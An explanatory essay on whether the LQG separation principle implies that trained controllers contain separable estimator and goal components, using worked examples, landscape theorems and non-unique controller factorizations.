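# Does a separable optimal solution imply a separable network? Estimators, controllers and the location of goals

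## What does it mean for an optimal controller to split into an estimator and a controller?

Control theory studies how to steer a changing system towards a goal using imperfect measurements. Engineers call this system the plant, whether it is a chemical reactor, an aircraft or a human arm. The plant's state at any moment is the set of numbers that, together with whatever acts on the plant from then on, determine its future behaviour. For a sliding block, these are its position and velocity. The controller usually has no direct access to the state. It receives observations that depend on the state but contain measurement noise, while random disturbances (process noise) keep pushing the plant around. A cost function expresses the goal as a number that the controller should keep low, which typically increases with the distance from a target and the effort of correcting it. A policy is a rule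 for choosing the next action based on everything observed so far, and the optimal policy has the lowest expected cost.

In one well-studied class of control problems, the optimal policy splits into an estimator, which turns noisy observations into a running estimate of the plant's state, and a control law, which turns that estimate into an action. Only the control law depends on the goal. This classical result might lead us to guess that a neural network trained on a control problem will have one part for its model of the world and another for its goal. Whether that guess is sound depends on exactly what is split in the classical result.

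### Linear-quadratic-Gaussian control

This class is called linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control. "Linear" means the next state is a weighted sum of the current state and the action, and the observation is a weighted sum of the state's components, each with added noise. "Quadratic" means the cost is a sum of squares, so doubling an error quadruples its cost. "Gaussian" means the noise follows a bell curve.

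With perfect sensors the optimal policy would be very simple: multiply the state by a gain and push the plant the other way by that amount. With noisy sensors the controller needs an estimate, and in LQG problems the best one comes from the Kalman filter. Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese, in *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*, describe estimators of this type as a real-time simulation of the plant. The simulation receives the same inputs as the plant, predicts the next observation, and corrects its estimate in proportion to the prediction error. The estimator gain, K, sets the size of that correction. The control gain, L, sets how strongly the action responds to the estimate. (Textbooks do not agree on the letters, and some use K and L the other way round.)

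The separation principle is the theorem that, under stated conditions, an engineer can design the estimator and the control law independently and combine them without losing optimality. In Stanford's lecture slides *Linear Quadratic Stochastic Control with Partial State Observation*, the optimal policy estimates the state without regard to the control problem, then uses the estimate as if it were the actual state. Russo (2023), in *Course Notes On Dynamic Optimization*, compares this to two friends dividing the work. One writes the controller and the other, a statistician, writes the estimator. Neither understands what the other did, but the combination is still optimal.

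### The one-unit example

The smallest problem that shows all this has a single number for its state. Think of a boat's distance from its course. The current pushes the boat about, a motor can shift it back, and the navigator has only an imprecise position reading:

x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) + w(t)

y(t) = x(t) + v(t)

Here x is the distance, u the action, w the push of the current (with variance 1) and y the reading, whose error v has variance V. The cost per step is x² + R·u², averaged over a long run. R sets the weight of effort relative to distance and is the only parameter of the goal in this example. The action at time t can depend on the reading at time t.

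Take the control gain first, and suppose that x is known exactly. Write P·x² for the cost still to come from a position x, apart from a constant. The best action minimises x² + R·u² + P·(x + u)². Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives u = −L·x with L = P/(R + P). Putting this action back into the expression leaves x²·(1 + P·R/(R + P)), and this must again equal P·x². Multiplying out gives

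P² = P + R.

For the estimator gain, let S be the variance of the error in the predicted position, just before a reading comes in. The best mixture of prediction and reading moves the estimate a fraction K = S/(S + V) of the way towards the reading, and leaves an error of variance S·V/(S + V). The next push of the current adds 1, after which the variance must be back at S. Hence

S² = S + V.

The two equations have the same form because LQG control and Kalman filtering are mathematical duals of each other. Todorov (2014), whose lecture slides set the two recursions side by side, warns that this form of duality does not extend beyond LQG problems. In the example it makes the arithmetic easy:

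| Quantity varied | Solution | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| R = 2 (effort cheap) | P = 2 | L = 1/2 |
| R = 6 (effort dear) | P = 3 | L = 1/3 |
| V = 2 (good sensor) | S = 2 | K = 1/2 |
| V = 6 (poor sensor) | S = 3 | K = 1/3 |

V appears nowhere in the derivation of L, and R appears nowhere in the derivation of K. The goal enters only L, and the noise enters only K. Even the average cost comes apart: the formula on the Stanford slides reduces here to P + (S − 1) per step. With R = 2 and V = 2 that is 3, of which 2 would remain if the sensor were perfect and 1 is the price of not knowing where the boat is. (In most plants the second term also depends on the cost weights.)

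Joined together, the two pieces are:

x̂(t) = x̂(t−1) + u(t−1) + K·[y(t) − x̂(t−1) − u(t−1)]

u(t) = −L·x̂(t)

where x̂ is the estimate. Suppose that both gains are 1/2 and that the last estimate was 4. The controller then acted with −2, so the estimator predicts a position of 2. The reading comes in at 3, the estimate moves half of the way, to 2.5, and the next action is −1.25.

### Why the two designs do not interfere

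The term u(t−1) in the estimator's equation is the action copy, which is the controller's last action fed back to the estimator as an input. Neuroscientists speak of an efference copy, which *A primer on corollary discharges* defines as a signal derived from a motor command and sent to the sensory processing stream. It helps the animal tell sensations it caused from those the world caused. In the boat example, an estimator without the copy would have predicted 4 instead of 2 and attributed the boat's movement to the current.

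The copy also carries the proof. Subtracting the estimator's equation from the plant's gives the estimation error, e = x − x̂:

e(t) = (1 − K)·[e(t−1) + w(t−1)] − K·v(t)

The action drops out because it appears in both the plant and the estimator, and the two terms cancel. The controller's actions therefore cannot affect the quality of the estimate, so there is no reason to choose them for that purpose. Russo gives this as one of two reasons why separation works. The other is that the cost is quadratic, so choosing the best action requires only the mean of the possible states. If the cost rose faster than quadratically for large errors, the best action might also depend on how uncertain the estimate is, even when the best guess is the same.

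This is why the usual conditions are linear dynamics and observations, Gaussian noise of known variance, a quadratic cost, and actions that the estimator has access to. These conditions are sufficient, but not all of them are necessary. *Dual Effect, Certainty Equivalence and Separation Revisited* (Derpich and Yüksel, 2022) notes that in discrete time separation also holds without Gaussian noise, although the best estimate is then no longer a linear function of the observations. *The Separation Principle in Stochastic Control, Redux* (Georgiou and Lindquist, 2011) proves a continuous-time version for a wide class of noise processes, including some that jump. It also points out that early proofs often assumed that the error does not depend on the policy. In continuous time a nonlinear policy might conceivably extract extra information from the observations, and this is not easy to rule out.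 The principle fails when actions also gather information, as when a website has to show an untested advertisement to find out whether people click on it.

Derpich and Yüksel distinguish two properties that occur together in LQG problems. Separation, in their usage, means that the optimal action depends on past data only through the expected state. Certainty equivalence is stronger because it also requires the controller to apply the same rule to the expected state that it would apply to a known state. This is why L does not depend on V. Here, a "separable solution" means one with certainty equivalence, in which the estimator and the controller are each designed without the other's data.

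### Policy, factoring, realization, architecture

So far everything has concerned equations. To get from there to a neural network one has to keep four things apart.

The policy is the rule that determines the next action from the sequence of readings so far. Two controllers that return the same action after every possible sequence have the same policy, however different they are inside.

Factoring an optimal controller means writing its rule on paper as two functions, one applied after the other. *Sensor Management in Multi-Stage Stochastic Control Problems with Imperfect State Information* (2025) splits the controller into an "estimation policy" that maps the data to a probability distribution over states and an "actuation policy" that maps that distribution to an action.

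The realization is a particular set of internal variables and weights that computes the policy. In a neural network, the internal variables are units, each holding a number, called its activation, that changes over time. The weights are the strengths of the connections between units, which training sets and which then stay fixed in ordinary use. A network is recurrent if activations at one step feed into the next, which gives it a memory. A controller for the boat needs memory because a single reading is a poor guide to the boat's position, and one memory unit is enough.

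The architecture is the number of units and the connections allowed between them, which the designer fixes before training. It limits the possible realizations but does not determine which one results.

The separation principle is a theorem that, for some control problems, the optimal controller can be split into an estimator and a controller. *Active Sensing Subserves Task-Level Control* (2026) calls it a design methodology, which is fair because an engineer who follows it will build a controller in two parts. Training doesn't follow this method. It adjusts weights until the actions are good, and networks with different internal structures can implement the same policy.

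### The tempting inference

It is still easy to infer from the theorem that a network that has learnt the optimal policy should contain a world model and a goal that one can find separately. The estimator looks like a world model because it contains a simulation of the plant, and the control gain looks like a goal because it is the only part that depends on the cost function. In the boat example, changing the goal from R = 2 to R = 6 changes L from 1/2 to 1/3 and leaves K the same, and nothing else in the controller has to change as long as the estimator receives the true action copy. Someone who found the corresponding place in a large network could perhaps change its goal and keep its knowledge and skill.

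Neuroscientists have similarly matched estimation and control to parts of the brain. *Out of control*, a review of control theory in stress and anxiety disorders, describes research that combines accounts of estimation and control with anatomy to propose a circuit in which the primary motor cortex is the feedback controller for the body's sense of its own position. This hypothesis may well be right, but the evidence for it has to come from anatomy and physiology. *Embodied sensorimotor control*, a review of computational models of movement, observes that the usual optimal-control formulation does not reflect the assumption that different brain regions implement the control of behaviour.

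A separable optimal solution does not imply a separable network, nor does the reverse hold. An entangled network can compute a separable solution. In a controller with one memory unit, for example, a single recurrent weight can depend on both K and L, so that no weight belongs to the estimator alone. A modular network can also compute an entangled solution. A designer may wire up one block called "estimator" and another called "controller", but training can still put goal-dependent information into the first block. There can even be good reason for this. Achille and Soatto (2017), in *A Separation Principle for Control in the Age of Deep Learning*, argue that a controller with video input should store only what its task requires, since most of what a camera picks up is irrelevant to steering. An estimator built this way is a separate component, but what it estimates depends on the controller's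 goal.

### A criterion for modular minds?

The most explicit attempt to connect the theorem to mechanism comes from cognitive science. In *The modularity of action and perception revisited*, Baltieri and Buckley (2018) consider the philosopher Jerry Fodor's idea that perception and motor control are modules, each with restricted access to information elsewhere in the mind. Critics often object that perception and action form a continuous loop through the environment. Baltieri and Buckley reply that this loop doesn't rule out modularity, because an LQG controller is also in constant feedback with its environment and still consists of an estimator and a control law. They instead propose the separation principle as a formal criterion, by which perception and action are modular where its conditions hold.

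Baltieri and Buckley list five conditions for this split: linearity, Gaussian noise, known noise variances, a quadratic cost, and known inputs, including a copy of the motor command. None is very plausible for an animal. Four of them can hold approximately, though, and an approximately linear system might be approximately separable. They regard the copy of the motor command as different in kind because it is either present or absent, and their argument depends mainly on it. In active inference, the brain predicts the sensations it should be receiving, and reflexes move the body to make those predictions come true. This theory does without the copy, and Baltieri and Buckley conclude that perception and action are inseparable in any system that works this way.

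The theorem does not justify using these conditions as a criterion for mechanisms. Baltieri and Buckley call the conditions "necessary and sufficient", but the results on non-Gaussian noise contradict this. More importantly, the conditions describe a control problem and the data available to the controller, not the controller's internal layout, so a system could satisfy all five even if estimation and control were thoroughly mixed inside it. Baltieri and Buckley also treat the action copy as more all-or-nothing than it is. In the boat example, the last action was −L times the last estimate, so an estimator can recompute it without a signal from the control side, but the estimator's own weights then depend on L, and therefore on the goal.

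Baltieri and Buckley (2019), in *Nonmodular architectures of cognitive systems based on active inference*, simulated an LQG agent and an active-inference agent that each had to bring a block on a frictionless surface to rest at a target. The LQG agent managed this from five random starting points, with accurate estimates throughout. When an outside force that its model did not include began to act, its estimates went wrong and the block drifted off the target. The active-inference agent kept the block on target under the same force, though its estimates of position and velocity were badly wrong even without the force. They had to be wrong because its model of the plant encoded the goal as an imaginary spring pulling the block towards the target, and the mismatch between this model and the observations drove the action.

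The simulation shows that a controller can work well when estimation and control are entangled, but it is weak evidence that the entanglement made the agent robust. Baltieri and Buckley attribute the robustness to integral control, a standard technique in which the controller accumulates past errors and pushes harder the longer they last. Engineers commonly fix the LQG agent's problem by adding the unknown force to the state, so that the filter estimates it too. A controller with that addition still consists of an estimator and a control law.

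## Can a network compute a separable controller without being separable itself?

Yes, and the boat's controller does so as soon as it becomes a network whose only input is the sensor reading. Since the last action was −L times the last estimate, the network needs no separate record of it:

h(t) = (1−K)(1−L)·h(t−1) + K·y(t)

u(t) = −L·h(t)

Here h is the activation of a single memory unit, and it equals the estimate x̂ at every step. The network has three weights: a memory weight (1−K)(1−L) from the unit to itself, an input weight K and an output weight −L. If both gains are 1/2, the memory weight is 1/4. With an old activation of 4 and a reading of 3, the new activation is 4/4 + 3/2 = 2.5 and the action is −1.25, as in the two-part controller.

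Changing the goal from R = 2 to R = 6 lowers L from 1/2 to 1/3. The output weight becomes −1/3, as expected, but the memory weight also changes, from 1/4 to 1/3. This is because the unit has to predict the boat's position at the next reading, which depends on how hard the motor pushes. With a larger penalty on effort, the motor pushes less, more of the old distance remains, and the unit has to keep more of its old activation. A poorer sensor (V = 6, with R still at 2) would also raise the memory weight to 1/3. The memory weight therefore depends on both the estimator and the control law, even though the network computes a policy that separates perfectly on paper.

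### Adding an action copy

Suppose the designer adds one connection, which feeds the last action back to the memory unit:

h(t) = (1−K)·[h(t−1) + u(t−1)] + K·y(t)

u(t) = −L·h(t)

L now appears only in the output weight. Raising R from 2 to 6 changes the output weight from −1/2 to −1/3 and leaves the other weights at 1/2. This network has the same policy as the one without the copy, but only this one is separable.

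The extra connection makes separation possible without forcing it. Let m be the memory weight and d the weight on the action copy. With an input weight of K and an output weight of −L, the network is optimal whenever

m − L·d = (1−K)(1−L).

When both gains are 1/2, the separable pair m = d = 1/2 satisfies this condition, but other pairs do too. With m = 1/4 and d = 0, the unit receives no input from the copy. With m = 0 and d = −1/2, the unit has no connection to itself, and all its memory runs through the copy. Only m = d = 1−K satisfies the condition for every value of L, so it is the only pair for which the memory unit's incoming weights don't depend on the goal.

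If the copy gave the network information it didn't already have, performance alone would single out the separable pair. For example, if an erratic motor delivered a little more or less than the controller commanded, and the copy contained the amount delivered, a network that ignored the copy would estimate the boat's position less well. But an efference copy derives from the command, which the network can work out from its own memory, so all the pairs do equally well.

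This also means that a network can perform the function of an action copy without a separate connection for it. *Descending Predictive Feedback* (2021), which compares optimal controllers with the sensorimotor system, notes that feedback similar to the efference copy occurs inside a controller even when there are no delays to compensate for. In the boat's network without the extra connection, this feedback is the factor (1−L) in the memory weight, so an anatomist would not find a separate pathway for it.

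### Controllers with more than one unit

For larger plants the gains become matrices, and the same thing happens. Write A for the plant's own dynamics, B for the effect of actions on the state and C for the way the state determines the readings. Zheng, Tang and Li (2021), in *Analysis of the Optimization Landscape of Linear Quadratic Gaussian (LQG) Control*, start from the textbook controller in continuous time. With L for the control gain and K for the estimator gain, as before, it is:

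dh/dt = (A − BL − KC)·h + K·y

u = −L·h

The matrix A − BL − KC drives the controller's memory, and it contains both gains. One of the examples that Zheng and colleagues use, a classic plant from a 1978 paper by John Doyle, has two state variables and one action, and all the components of both gains happen to be 5. The memory weights then add up as follows:

| Connection | Plant | Control gain | Estimator gain | Weight |
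|---|---|---|---|---|
| unit 1 to itself | 1 | 0 | −5 | −4 |
| unit 2 to unit 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| unit 1 to unit 2 | 0 | −5 | −5 | −10 |
| unit 2 to itself | 1 | −5 | 0 | −4 |

Someone who had only the finished network could read off the −10 but not the two parts that make it up. If the network also received a copy of its actions, the two parts could again be cleanly separated. The actions would enter the memory through B, the memory matrix would become A − KC, and L would appear only in the output weights.

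In discrete time, the exact expression for the memory weight depends on when the reading arrives. *Neural optimal feedback control with local learning rules* (2021), which proposes how a neural circuit might do Kalman filtering and control, points out that biological sensory feedback is always delayed, so an animal has to act before the latest observation arrives. If the boat's controller has to act one reading behind, its memory weight is 1 − L − K instead of (1−K)(1−L). This is zero when both gains are 1/2, and 1/6 when R = 6. Changing only the goal would therefore add a connection from the unit to itself.

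### Mixed variables and goal-dependent dynamics

"Entangled" can mean two things here, and only one of them is a matter of description.

A network that controls a sliding block might have one unit for the block's position and one for its velocity. It might equally have one unit that holds position plus velocity and another that holds position minus velocity. Neither of these mixed units represents position alone, but half the sum of their activations gives the position and half their difference gives the velocity. If the first network outputs −(position) − 2·(velocity), the mixed network produces the same output with weights of −1.5 and 0.5. A change of coordinates converts one network into the other and completely undoes this kind of mixing.

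Training can produce such mixtures. Zheng and colleagues used gradient descent to train a controller for Doyle's plant, with some of the weights held at 0 or 1. The trained network has the same policy as the textbook controller, but its memory weights, 0 and 1 in the first row and −26 and −8 in the second, are very different from those in the table above. The textbook estimate of the first state variable is 25 times the first activation plus 5 times the second, and the estimate of the other is −30 times the first activation plus 5 times the second.

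Even after a researcher has recovered the two estimates, the memory's dynamics depend on the goal, since the weight of −10 contains the control gain. No change of coordinates can remove the gain from the memory altogether, because changes of coordinates preserve the memory matrix's eigenvalues, which determine how the activations die away or oscillate when no input arrives. For Doyle's plant, the eigenvalues are −4 ± 3.16i in both the textbook network and the trained one. Their sum, −8, is 2 − 5 − 5, where one 5 comes from the control gain and the other from the estimator gain.

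The boat shows the same thing with a single number. Doubling the unit's scale doubles the input weight and halves the output weight, but the memory weight stays at 1/4 under R = 2 and 1/3 under R = 6. If the readings fall to zero, that fraction of the activation remains after each step.

An action copy doesn't remove this dependence, since the policy is the same and the network as a whole still loses old information at the same rate. But it can route the dependence through the output weight. If someone cut the copy in the separable network and set the readings to zero, half of the activation would remain after each step under either goal.

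### The landscape that training descends

Gradient descent, the usual way of training a network, repeatedly changes all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss. If separated coordinates gave a lower loss than mixed ones, training would tend towards them.

As Zheng and colleagues recall, it is well known that a change of coordinates does not change the LQG cost. In the boat's network without an action copy, the cost depends only on the memory weight and on the product of the input and output weights, which is −1/4 at the optimum for R = V = 2. Input and output weights of 1/2 and −1/2 therefore give the same cost as 1 and −1/4, or −1/4 and 1. In the last case, the unit holds the motor command itself. Its output weight can stay at 1 under every goal, and a change of goal then changes the memory and input weights instead.

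The main theorem of Zheng and colleagues goes further by describing stationary points, where the gradient is zero and gradient descent would stop. The network is linear, has as many memory units as the plant has state variables, and cannot use a reading at the moment it arrives. A stationary point is minimal if no network with fewer units could compute the same policy. The theorem states that every minimal stationary point is globally optimal and that any two differ only by a change of coordinates.

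With n units, these optimal networks form a surface of n² dimensions. A controller with one reading and one action has n² + 2n weights, so the choice of coordinates accounts for 4 of the 8 dimensions with two units, and 10,000 of the 10,200 with a hundred. Networks in which each unit holds one state variable are a tiny part of that surface, and their cost is the same as that of the others, so minimizing the cost does not favor them during training.

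The word "minimal" excludes some cases. In one example, the textbook controller has two units, but the second has no influence on the action, even indirectly. Zheng and colleagues replace it with a unit that has no connections to the rest of the network, and the controller remains optimal. The new network's eigenvalues are −3 and −1 instead of −3 and −4, so no change of coordinates turns one network into the other. The new network does not estimate the second state variable, so an optimal network can lack part of the textbook estimator rather than just contain it in a mixed form.

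The 2021 paper left open whether the landscape also has bad local minima, where training could get stuck above the lowest cost. *No Spurious Local Minima in Full-Order Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* (Zheng and Tang, 2026) proves that there are none when the network has the full number of units. It also shows that a change of coordinates turns any local minimum into another local minimum, so the tie between coordinates holds here too. The proof draws on *Policy Optimization in the Linear Quadratic Gaussian Problem*, a 2025 frequency-domain analysis that describes a controller only by the relation between its incoming and outgoing signals, which does not depend on the choice of coordinates.

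The results differ when the network has too few units. For one plant with two state variables, Zheng and Tang find that a one-unit network has two local minima, with costs of about 7.4 and 18. For another, the best one-unit network has a cost only about 1 per cent above the optimum (5.66 against 5.60), even though a single unit cannot hold separate estimates of two variables.

All these results describe where training can stop, but getting there may take a very long time. Zheng and colleagues tried plain gradient descent over all the weights from random starting points on four problems, and it never converged within 10,000 steps.

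The two gains also don't develop independently during training, even if the designer gives each its own parameters. Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) study this arrangement in *On the Optimization Landscape of Observer-based Dynamic Linear Quadratic Control* and find that the gradient for each gain depends on the other. In the boat example, suppose that R = V = 2 and that early in training K is 1, so that the estimate is the latest reading. The best control gain L is then about 0.29, because a strong response to such a noisy estimate wastes effort and pushes the boat about. The best L becomes 1/2 only when K reaches its own optimum.

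Duan and colleagues also consider a cost summed from a random starting state instead of averaged over a long run. With that cost, the standard pair of gains is generally not a stationary point, but it is one if the estimator's initial error is uncorrelated with its initial estimate.

### What could break the tie

Many networks are trained with a penalty on large weights as well as the task's cost function, and the wiring is usually restricted. The penalty and the restrictions can favour some coordinates over others, but they need not favour separation.

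In the boat's network without a copy, a very light penalty on the squares of the weights leaves the product of the input and output weights almost unchanged but makes the two equal in size, at √(KL) each. When both gains are 1/2, each weight is 1/2, which happens to be the textbook solution. With R = 6, both weights shrink to about 0.41. The penalty therefore breaks the tie by making the input weight depend on the goal too.

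With an action copy, the penalty works against separation even more clearly. If the reading and output weights stay at 1/2 and −1/2, the separable pair m = d = 1/2 has a sum of squares of 0.5. Ignoring the copy reduces this to 0.0625, and the lowest possible value is 0.05, at m = 0.2 and d = −0.1. A preference for few connections also works against separation, since either the memory weight or the copy weight can be zero, but the separable pair needs both to be nonzero.

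Results for a single unit may not generalise. In a large plant where each variable interacts with only a few others, units that hold one variable each may need far fewer connections than mixed units. Tseng and Anderson (2020), in *Synthesis to Deployment*, describe something like this for controllers spread over a physical network. When disturbances must stay local, the direct formula for the controller produces a dense structure that is awkward to build, while another realization of the same controller stays sparse. A penalty on connections would favour the sparse one. But this sparsity follows the layout of the plant, and it can separate position from velocity while leaving the control gain in the memory weights.

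Limits on the wiring can have equally arbitrary effects. In the experiment on Doyle's plant, Zheng and colleagues fixed half of the weights at 0 or 1, which left only one optimal network. Gradient descent found this network from several starting points, but each of the four remaining weights (−26, −8, 25 and −50) depends on both gains.

If the restrictions are too strict, the network can no longer compute the optimal policy. *Internal feedback in the cortical perception-action loop enables fast and accurate behavior* (2022) identifies three internal feedback pathways in the optimal controller, which run from action back toward sensing. In its example with delayed sensing, a controller without internal feedback performs far worse than one with it.

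Changing the goal during training is a more promising way to favour separation. If the same memory and copy weights had to work for many values of L, and only the output weight changed with the goal, m = d = 1−K would be the one pair that always worked. Whether trained networks would learn this pair is an empirical question.

### Fixed goals and supplied goals

So far the goal has been constant, which affects where one can hope to find it. In the boat's network, R influences the weights, but no unit holds R or L. The single activation holds only the estimated distance. A researcher who recorded this activation over a thousand voyages could not correlate it with R, because R never changed. The goal does affect the activation's variance, which is 4/3 when R = 2 and 9/5 when R = 6, but to notice this, the researcher would need a second network for comparison or a good theory of the expected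 variance.

A fixed target works the same way. Suppose the boat should stay at a distance g from its old course, so that the cost per step is (x − g)² + R·u². The optimal action is then −L·(x̂ − g). If g is always 8 and both gains are 1/2, the network without a copy needs to add a constant of 4 to its output and 2 to its memory unit at each step. These constants are called biases, and training sets them along with the weights. The 4 is L times g, so the target can't be read even from the output bias alone.

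If the target instead differs from voyage to voyage and the network receives it as an input, the network has to act differently after the same readings when the target is 8 than when it is 3. The weights are the same, so some activation must differ. If the target arrives only at the start of the voyage, the network also has to remember it, which takes more memory than one unit for the boat's position can provide.

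It doesn't follow that some unit holds the target alone. Without an action copy, g has to reach the memory unit as well as the output, since the prediction of the boat's movement must allow for a motor that is steering towards g. The network can also subtract the target from each reading before the reading enters memory:

h(t) = (1−K)(1−L)·h(t−1) + K·[y(t) − g]

u(t) = −L·h(t)

With the right starting value, the unit now holds the estimated distance from the target. The controller needs only this distance, so the policy remains optimal. However, one activation now combines the state estimate and the target.

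A linear network can take a target as an input because the target only has to be added or subtracted, but supplying R as an input would require nonlinear units. R determines how strongly the action responds to the estimate, so the network would have to multiply one changing quantity by another. Without an action copy, it would need two such multiplications, one for the output and one for the memory, because the rate at which the unit's memory decays also depends on L.

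## Can one controller be split in more than one way?

A controller can usually be split in more than one way, even when it is as simple as the boat's. The previous section started with two known gains and showed how they enter a network's weights. A researcher studying a trained agent has to work backwards, from the weights to the gains and from the control gain to the goal, and more than one answer often fits.

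### Two agents with the same network

Consider two optimal agents, neither of which has an action copy. One has a poor sensor and cheap effort, the other a good sensor and dear effort:

| | Poor sensor, cheap effort | Good sensor, dear effort |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise V | 6 | 2 |
| Effort weight R | 2 | 6 |
| Estimator gain K | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Control gain L | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Memory weight | 1/3 | 1/3 |
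| Input weight | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Output weight | −1/2 | −1/3 |

The memory weights are equal, and the input weight times the output weight is −1/6 in both columns. The two agents are therefore the same network with the memory unit scaled differently. The unit's activation in the second agent is always 1.5 times its activation in the first. If both agents start from zero and receive readings of 6 and then 3, both produce actions of −1 and then −5/6.

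This doesn't depend on the particular numbers, because the policy contains the gains only in the products K·L and (1−K)(1−L), and neither changes when K and L are swapped. Caution from a poor sensor therefore looks exactly like caution from a heavy penalty on effort. Someone who has the complete policy and all the weights, but knows nothing about the sensor, cannot tell whether R is 2 or 6.

### How to find a split in a finished controller

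Control engineers have a general method that produces both answers. Alazard (2012), in *Control design and gain-scheduling using observer-based structures*, presents a version that builds on his 1999 work with Apkarian. The method starts with a plant and any controller that stabilizes it, meaning that the two together settle down again after a disturbance. It then rewrites the controller as an estimator and a control law, even if it wasn't designed that way.

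The starting point is the set of eigenvalues of the closed loop, that is, of plant and controller joined together. Calculating them takes only the plant's equations and the controller's weights. For the boat they are the two solutions of

λ² − (1 − g + m)·λ + m = 0

where m is the memory weight and g is the input weight times the output weight, with the sign reversed. With m = 1/3 and g = 1/6, the solutions are 1/2 and 2/3.

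In a controller made of an estimator and a control law, one eigenvalue belongs to each part. The control law's eigenvalue is 1 − L, the fraction of the boat's distance that would remain after each step if the sensor were perfect. The estimator's is 1 − K, the fraction of the estimation error that remains. The calculation gives the eigenvalues as 1/2 and 2/3 but doesn't show which is which, so the engineer has to decide. Assigning 1/2 to the control law gives L = 1/2 and K = 1/3, and assigning 2/3 to it gives L = 1/3 and K = 1/2. These are the two agents in the table.

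A plant with n state variables and a controller with n units together have 2n closed-loop eigenvalues. The engineer assigns n of these to the control law and the rest to the estimator. For each assignment, the engineer looks for a matrix that translates estimates of the plant's state into the controller's activations, then derives the gains from it. Alazard writes of "a combinatoric of solutions". There are up to 6 assignments for two state variables and up to 184,756 for ten.

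Repeated eigenvalues reduce the number of choices. In Alazard's simple model of a missile, the eigenvalues are −2, −2, −2 and −1, so there are two choices. He assigns −1 and −2 to the control law and obtains a control gain of (3, 3) and an estimator gain of (4, 5). The other choice gives a control gain of (5, 4) and an estimator gain of (3, 3). Doyle's plant from the previous section allows three choices for the same controller. The first gives the gains of 5 used there, the second gives a control gain of about (1.9, 2.8) and an estimator gain of about (7.2, 13.1), and the third gives a control gain of about (13.1, 7.2) and an estimator gain of about (2.8, 1.9).

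Alazard's rules for choosing a split give the control law the eigenvalues closest to the plant's own, which keeps its gain small, and give the estimator fast ones, so that its errors die away quickly. These rules are sensible for finding a convenient form of the controller, but they are poor evidence of how the controller came to be. For the boat, whose own eigenvalue is 1, they always assign 2/3 to the control law, which is correct for the agent with the good sensor but not for the one with the poor sensor.

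In a larger example involving a launch vehicle, Alazard notes that the controller can be rewritten in more than one way. He could choose between them because he had designed the controller himself and knew which eigenvalues came from the filter, but a researcher studying a trained network has no such record.

### Where the method fails

The method needs a stabilizing controller, and even then some ways of assigning the eigenvalues are impossible. If the actions cannot influence some part of the plant's motion, no control gain can change the corresponding eigenvalue, so it must be assigned to the control law. If the sensors cannot detect some part of the motion, no estimator gain can change its eigenvalue, so it must be assigned to the estimator.

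The gains can also be complex numbers. Alazard's example is a plant with one state variable, for which one good controller has gains of 1 + i and 1 − i. The same can happen with the boat. With a memory weight of 1/2, an input weight of 1/2 and an output weight of −1, the boat returns to its course with some overshoot, and the two gains are (1 + i)/2 and (1 − i)/2. No combination of V and R makes this controller optimal, so requiring real gains does rule out some non-optimal controllers. According to Alazard, a real solution always exists when the plant has an even number of state variables.

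The split also depends on the size of the controller. If the controller has more units than the plant has state variables, the rewritten version needs an extra dynamic term, called the Youla parameter. This term takes in the estimator's prediction error and adds a correction to the action, so the action is no longer just an estimate multiplied by a gain. If the controller has fewer units, they can hold only some combinations of the state variables, and sometimes the engineer has to simplify the model of the plant before the method works.

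### Estimators without memory

Antsaklis (1987), in *Observer Based Block Realizations of Stabilizing Output Controllers*, proves that every stabilizing controller of the usual kind can be realized as an observer, which is an estimator of the plant's state or of some function of it. His second example shows that this observer can be a single constant. The plant is unstable and has two state variables, and the controller multiplies the current reading by −5, with no memory or prediction. The reading is half the first state variable plus the second, so −5 times the reading equals −2.5 times the first variable minus 5 times the second. Antsaklis therefore treats the constant as an observer of this function of the state.

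The boat has an equally simple controller that multiplies each reading by −1/2. Here m = 0 and g = 1/2, so the eigenvalues are 0 and 1/2. In one split, K is 1 and L is 1/2, so the sensor is perfect and R is 2. In the other, K is 1/2 and L is 1, so the sensor is noisy with V = 2 and there is no penalty on effort. The second split needs no memory because the boat always corrects its full estimated distance, so its predicted distance at the next step is always zero. Under either split, the device is an optimal estimator followed by an optimal control law, even though it would be odd to look for a world model in something that only halves its input and reverses the sign.

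One can even choose the control gain in advance. Zhang, Ukil and colleagues (2022) show in *Sample Complexity for Evaluating the Robust Linear Observer's Performance* that any stabilizing controller can be realized with a fixed control gain and a suitable estimator. The fixed gain must itself stabilize the plant and have full column rank, which requires at least as many actions as state variables. The estimator has to compensate for any shortcomings of the chosen gain, so it will generally be more complicated than a Kalman filter with one constant gain. They also describe the reverse arrangement, credited to Alazard and Apkarian, in which the estimator gain is fixed and the feedback compensates.

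Alazard's chapter describes how to construct, for a given plant and controller, a set of disturbances and a cost for which that controller is the only optimal one. The construction works whenever a suitable translation between estimates and activations exists. If a researcher is free to choose the disturbances and the cost after seeing the controller, finding a problem that it solves optimally is weak evidence about the problem that shaped it.

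The rewritten controllers are still useful. In the missile example, Alazard uses them to monitor the missile's angle from inside the controller and to change smoothly from one controller to another. Blending the original weights of two controllers failed to stabilize the missile partway through the change, whereas blending the rewritten versions worked throughout. This is a good reason to use a split, but it does not show that the split was already in the controller.

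### Planners and rewards

A similar problem arises in inferring what people want from what they do. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) divides an agent into a reward function, which assigns a value to each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the agent's skill and biases. The paper assumes an observer who knows both the environment and the policy perfectly.

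Every reward function is compatible with every policy, because for any policy there is a planner that produces it whatever the reward. Both readings of the boat example assume that the agent is competent. Without that assumption, we could also read the boat's controller as trying to leave its course as fast as possible and failing completely.

Preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out such a planner, however absurd it seems. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward together by the length of the shortest program that describes them. A program for any compatible pair can also produce the policy by running the planner on the reward. A few more lines turn the policy into a degenerate pair, such as a reward of 1 for whatever the agent does and 0 for everything else, with a planner that picks the action with the highest immediate reward. The degenerate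 pairs are therefore always within a few lines of the shortest. Reversing the sign of the reward and making the planner minimize instead of maximize also takes only a few lines, so simplicity cannot be used to tell a goal from its opposite.

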